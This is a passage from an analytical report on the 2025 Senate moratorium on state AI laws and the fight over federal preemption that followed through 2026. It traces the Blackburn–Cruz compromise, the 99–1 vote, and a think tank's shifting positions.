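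State chatbot disclosure laws, as written, would probably not have survived the moratorium because they impose duties only when AI is involved. Utah requires certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, and Maine passed a law in June 2025 against passing off a chatbot as a human.

Chilson's remedy could work, but a rule that covered chatbots and human staff might not have qualified for the exemption, which compared AI with other "models and systems". A safer version would cover every automated system that customers interact with, including old scripted ones. That would regulate more businesses to satisfy a measure meant to reduce regulation, and a legislature would have to pass it first. Until then, a state could still pursue a company that lied about its chatbot. Senator Kirk Cullimore, the sponsor of Utah's bill, said deceptive practices were already illegal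 and that his bill "just clarifies liability when AI is involved". It would be harder for a state to pursue a company that said nothing about its chatbot.

The remedy is less useful where no older technology does the same job. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports gave Hendrix the examples of facial recognition and realistic deepfakes, and asked what a court would compare them with. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology mentioned a rule requiring a human to review an AI-recommended treatment before a hospital acts on it. A state would probably have to refer to AI, or something like it, to write that rule.

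**Tennessee's ELVIS Act**, the *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, is the hardest of the three. It never mentions AI. It gives everyone a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, and defines a voice to include a simulation of it. Two of its liability clauses cover using someone's voice or likeness in advertising without consent and knowingly making it available to the public without authorisation. On their face, these clauses apply equally to human impersonation and voice cloning by software, so they had a good chance of surviving the moratorium.

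The third clause covers anyone who distributes an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) reads it as taking "direct aim at AI platforms". A company could have argued that the clause in effect regulates AI because no comparable non-AI product exists, and Tennessee could have answered that the wording covers any technology.

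A violation of the act is also a misdemeanour, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), so the exception for criminal penalties might have let prosecutors enforce the act even if musicians could not sue under it.

O'Donoghue thought the Senate's version would probably void the Tennessee act, but Cruz said it did "not impact in any way" that law, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Wont Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) still treated the act as an open question that December, and had found no court decisions that did much to clarify what "generally applicable" would mean for AI.

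### Lichfield's narrower pause

Lichfield accepted part of Chilson's case. He thought Illinois did not need a special ban on racial discrimination by hiring software, because racial discrimination in hiring was already illegal. But he doubted that existing law would cover every case, since AI might enable harms that no legislator had thought of.

He therefore wanted the pause to cover only rules on developers, not rules on use. Supporters wanted a "learning period", and he argued that the best way to learn was to let fifty states try different rules and watch the results. AI companies would benefit too, because evidence from the states could help them resist bad federal rules later.

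This approach would have saved the chatbot disclosure duty as written, since that duty governs how a business uses AI. It would also have saved most of the ELVIS Act. The Act's clause on toolmakers would still have been in doubt because it restricts what developers can distribute, so Lichfield's line would also have needed careful drafting.

### The compromise wording

The Blackburn–Cruz compromise of late June listed kinds of protected laws in an attempt to settle such doubts. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* reproduces the clause, which exempted generally applicable laws, "such as" those on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, or a person's name, image, voice or likeness. To qualify, a law also had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" to "reasonably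 effectuate" its broader purpose.

Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, that the named laws would probably not be protected. They read the burden test as applying to the whole list, partly because a comma separated the test from the last item, common law (law that judges develop through their decisions). They also thought applying the test to common law alone would make little sense, since common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI in particular. On this reading, the ELVIS Act would fail the test because almost all of its effect falls on AI companies.

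Chilson disagreed. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports his view that the expanded exemption made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive. The wording supports him, because the senators used "such as" to list voice and likeness laws as examples of generally applicable ones, which undercut the argument that the ELVIS Act was really an AI law. The senators would also have had no reason to name such laws if they always failed the burden test.

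Whether the ELVIS Act's burden on AI is "disproportionate" depends largely on what a court measures it against. It would look disproportionate compared with the burden on other technologies, but much less so compared with the law's purpose, because a state that wants to stop people copying voices will naturally burden the tools that copy them. The drafters mentioned both the burden and the purpose without explaining how to weigh them.

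The two conclusions are also less opposed than they sound. Chilson was comparing the compromise with the earlier text, while Arnold and Bullock were predicting the final result, and a law's chances could improve but still be poor. However, among general laws that the senators did not name, Arnold and Bullock thought the new test could put at risk some facial recognition and data protection laws that the earlier wording would have spared.

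Thierer had the opposite worry, predicting in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI "without calling it such". He argued that the list only clarified what was already exempt. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, warned that the moratorium would block even old robocall laws, including an Arkansas law from 1981, because they treat automatic diallers differently from human callers. Her claim seems doubtful, since a machine that only dials numbers does not obviously produce the score, classification or recommendation that the definition of an automated decision system required.

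Arnold and Bullock expected that companies could sue to stop a state from enforcing a law against them. Tennessee might therefore have had to win an argument about the word "disproportionate" before enforcing its ELVIS Act, and a case that took two or three years would have used up about half of the five-year pause.

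## The 99–1 Senate vote and the institute's response

### From a ban to a condition on grants

The House text would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz expected that to fail under the Byrd rule, so the version his committee released on 5 June 2025 turned the ban into a condition on federal grants from BEAD, which pays to extend broadband to places that lack it. A state could still enforce its AI laws, but it would lose money if it did. According to Reason, the commerce secretary could withhold a share of $500 million in new BEAD funds, intended for AI infrastructure, from any state that regulated AI models over the next ten years.

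Many people in Washington still expected the provision to fail. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an Obsolete article critical of the moratorium, reported that Senator John Cornyn and Vice President JD Vance both predicted this. But the law firm Mintz (2025) reported that on 22 June the Senate parliamentarian found that Cruz's version satisfied the rule. She reopened the question four days later.

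Congress had given the BEAD broadband program about $42.5 billion in 2021, and Cruz's wording might have let the Commerce Department take that money back from states with AI laws, even if they never asked for any of the new $500 million. After the parliamentarian reviewed the wording a second time, the drafters made clear that a state would risk its share of the $42.5 billion only if it accepted some of the new money.

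If the government had divided both funds evenly among the fifty states, each would have received $10 million in new money on top of $850 million in existing money. A state could have lost all $860 million if it took the $10 million and then enforced an AI law, but it could have avoided that risk by turning the $10 million down.

This helps explain why accounts of the provision differ so much. Insurance Journal reported that it would only have kept states that regulate AI out of the new fund, which leaves out the risk to states that took the new money. Senator Maria Cantwell's office said in the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the text of 25 June held $42 billion "hostage". That was a reasonable reading of the wording at the time, but the drafters revised the text the next day.

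The condition was much weaker than the House ban for the institute's purposes. Chilson and Barkley worried most about California, which was rich enough to refuse the money and keep its laws. Obsolete compared Montana and New York, which were due similar amounts from BEAD. Montana's grant equalled 22 per cent of its state budget, and New York's 0.3 per cent. The pressure to accept would have fallen mainly on rural states, which tend to regulate less anyway.

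Before the vote, the institute published a reply to Republican governors who were sceptical of the provision. Obsolete complained that neither this reply nor the factsheet from Cruz's committee mentioned that states could lose their share of the $42.5 billion. If so, the omission was serious, because in many states the governor alone could have decided whether to take the new money.

The same article calls the institute "Koch-backed", a reference to Charles Koch, the industrialist who founded Stand Together. It also repeats Chilson's statement to Politico that the institute's donors were "Silicon Valley and Austin types". This description lends some support to Bloomberg's label "tech-backed", though it doesn't name any donors.

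### The five-year deal

Any senator could move to strike the provision, and the motion needed only a simple majority. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it, four Republicans would be enough. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had already written to the majority leader, John Thune, asking him to remove the provision, and Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed the letter too. Two more Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had expressed concerns. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI rules and objected to putting popular internet grants at risk.

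Blackburn's vote therefore mattered a great deal to Cruz. Over the last weekend of June, she agreed to a version that cut the pause from ten years to five and added the list of protected kinds of law, with its "undue or disproportionate burden" test. This version kept the condition on broadband money.

Blackburn withdrew from the agreement late on Monday 30 June, about a day after it was made. In a statement reproduced in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She spoke on the Senate floor a few hours later, and *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* (Andrews) quotes the speech. Blackburn said that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or digital copies of performers.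 "But you know who has passed it?" she asked. "It is our states."

Blackburn, the senator who ended the moratorium, was willing to override state laws, but only if Congress replaced them. She said in her statement that states should keep these powers until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Congress could in time choose the best of the states' approaches and make them national standards.

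### The roll call

The operative text of the amendment is "Strike section 40012." The copy on Blackburn's Senate website lists Blackburn and Cantwell as its sponsors. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) adds Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, and Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Markey had introduced the same amendment with Cantwell earlier on 30 June, before Blackburn joined her, which may be why reporters listed him.

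The Senate Press Gallery's official log for the day, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), confirms the 99–1 count. It records that Cruz spoke about AI at 4:04 a.m., that voting on amendment 2814 had begun by 4:09, and that the Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24. *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), a page on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, gives the roll call number as 363.

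Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against. He also voted against the whole bill later that day, so his earlier vote is hard to explain as loyalty to his party's leaders.

MeriTalk and Andrews both report that Cruz voted to remove his own provision; only Tillis voted no. In his floor remarks, Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse of the five-year version, which he said President Trump had called "a terrific agreement." According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, these interests included China, Governor Gavin Newsom and the leader of a teachers' union. Cruz did not mention the Republican governors who had opposed him. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes The Hill's report that he also admitted a good number of senators would rather have avoided the vote.

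### What the margin measures

Cruz's last remark explains much of the margin. Once Blackburn had changed sides, the provision's supporters could expect to lose. Voting to keep it would have put them on record against child safety laws, and often against their own governors, without saving it. The 99–1 vote therefore mostly reflects senators' reluctance to publicly back a provision they expected to fail, rather than how many had opposed the moratorium all along.

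The likely count before the vote is a better measure of opposition to the moratorium than the final 99–1 tally. The Democratic caucus probably supplied 47 votes, and Blackburn, Hawley and Paul brought the total to 50. Collins or one of the undecided Republicans would have given opponents a narrow majority. Chilson's forecast in late June that the provision had "a real shot" looks more sensible against that count than against the final one. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also cautions that the way Cruz had shaped the provision to fit the reconciliation rules affected the vote (Center for American Progress).

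The House vote in May is just as poor a measure of support for the moratorium. Representatives were voting on the entire budget bill, which passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later threatened to oppose the bill if it came back with the moratorium in it.

But many Republicans did oppose the provision. Cantwell's office counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against it, though Blackburn put the number of attorneys general at 37. PBS reported that the 17 were a majority of the party's governors and that Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led them. The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, also opposed the provision.

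Opponents had feared that Thune would slip the moratorium back into the bill through a final package of amendments, but he didn't, and the Senate passed the bill 51–50 without it. The House accepted the Senate's text on 3 July by 218 votes to 214, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy.

### The institute's reaction

Chilson told Reason that the outcome was disappointing but not surprising. He said Congress still had "a job to do" in setting up a federal framework that would keep the country open to innovation, "and that work continues". This seems to be the institute's only reaction in the days after the vote, and no formal statement has surfaced.

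Barkley and Edward Longe almost certainly wrote their joint article before the Senate voted, though it looks like a second response because the James Madison Institute's website dates it 2 July. They wrote about "the proposed congressional moratorium" in the present tense, warned of what would happen "if Congress fails to act", and never mentioned the vote. The Washington Times had published the article first, so 2 July may only be the day Longe's institute reposted it.

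### The executive order

The next attempt came in November 2025, when Trump asked Republicans in Congress to put preemption into the annual defence bill or pass it separately. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* also describes a draft executive order that leaked that month. The order would have created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states whose laws conflicted with the president's AI plan. The White House held the draft back after Republicans objected, but Trump signed an order on state AI laws in December.

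Both parts of the draft resemble requests that Chilson and Josh Smith made to the administration in March 2025, though others had made similar requests. Such an order is much weaker than the moratorium because the president can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state's law.

The institute does not appear to have commented publicly on the signed order. When Chilson praised Trump's record on AI the following spring, he mentioned the administration's AI Action Plan and its research programme, the Genesis Mission, but not the order. The omission does not imply disapproval, given what he and Smith had requested.

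### Two letters to Congress

On 28 January 2026, Chilson and representatives of more than 40 other organisations signed a letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Thierer also signed. The conservative advocacy group organised the letter, according to Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*. The letter is firmer evidence of the institute's position than Chilson's April 2025 testimony, which carried a disclaimer, because the signatories wrote "on behalf of our respective organizations".

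The letter asked Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it worked on a lasting national framework. The signatories insisted that they did not want to leave AI unregulated. Their proposal sounded more moderate than the 2025 moratorium, but it too would have Congress override state laws first and write its own rules later, if it agreed on any. The letter didn't specify how long the preemption should last or which laws it should cover.

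In March, the White House published a four-page outline for federal AI legislation that paired preemption with proposals on other subjects, including child safety, fraud and intellectual property. On 24 March, Chilson signed a second coalition letter, published by Independent Women (2026), which urged Congress to adopt the outline. The signatories no longer described preemption as temporary and asked instead for "a consistent national standard for AI development". They also accepted that states had an important role in enforcing their laws to protect children and consumers and to prevent fraud.

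| Date | What Chilson or the institute backed | How long | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Preemption of restrictive state AI rules | not stated | a "consistent national regulatory landscape", contents not stated |
| May–June 2025 | The moratorium | ten years, later five | none |
| January 2026 | Temporary preemption of certain AI-specific laws | not stated | to follow later |
| March 2026 | The White House framework | no time limit mentioned | proposed together with preemption |

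The institute went from supporting a pause without federal rules to supporting a national standard that included some. In March 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* described a consensus after the moratorium fight that there should be "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework". Some supporters of preemption had seen the need for federal rules from the start. Representative Jay Obernolte, whom the House committee's chairman credited with the moratorium's language, had said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

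### Chilson's defence of the framework

In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) compared the White House outline to a term sheet, the short list of main points that companies exchange before negotiating a full contract. Critics had dismissed the outline as empty, and he replied that each of its seven sections took a position on bills already before Congress. He cited the coalition letter as evidence of wide support, without mentioning that he had signed it.

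Some critics also said the framework would give AI companies immunity, as they had said of the moratorium. They compared it to Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. Chilson answered that Section 230 limits claims people could otherwise bring under existing law, while the framework would stop states from creating new claims against developers for harm that other people cause with their models. A victim could still sue under ordinary tort law.

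The distinction is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. If someone uses a model to commit fraud, the victim can sue the fraudster, but can hold the developer liable only if a court finds it negligent or otherwise at fault under existing law. If existing law doesn't cover the developer, a state could not extend it. Chilson had asked Congress in April 2025 to limit developers' liability for misuse by third parties, so this part of the framework continued his earlier position.

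He also repeated the patchwork argument, writing that novel state laws would make it "impossible" for any company to comply with fifty legal regimes at once. He gave no example of two laws that a company could not obey together. Obsolete's writer had asked moratorium supporters for such an example in June 2025, and Chilson had pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Differing definitions create legal work, but they don't make compliance impossible.

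### Preemption at the end of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, the most specific bipartisan proposal since then. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

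The draft was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium because it concerned how companies develop models rather than every use of automated decisions. A state law requiring businesses to disclose their chatbots would probably have survived. The draft also included a federal replacement for the state laws it overrode, which had been Blackburn's condition. The institute's views on the draft and on the federal AI bills that members of Congress were discussing in the autumn are not publicly known.

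ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general preemption of state AI laws, and the elections have not made one clearly more likely. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the incoming Congress want heavy regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. He sees room for a modest federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy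 group, has fought every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 and at the end of November still argued that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
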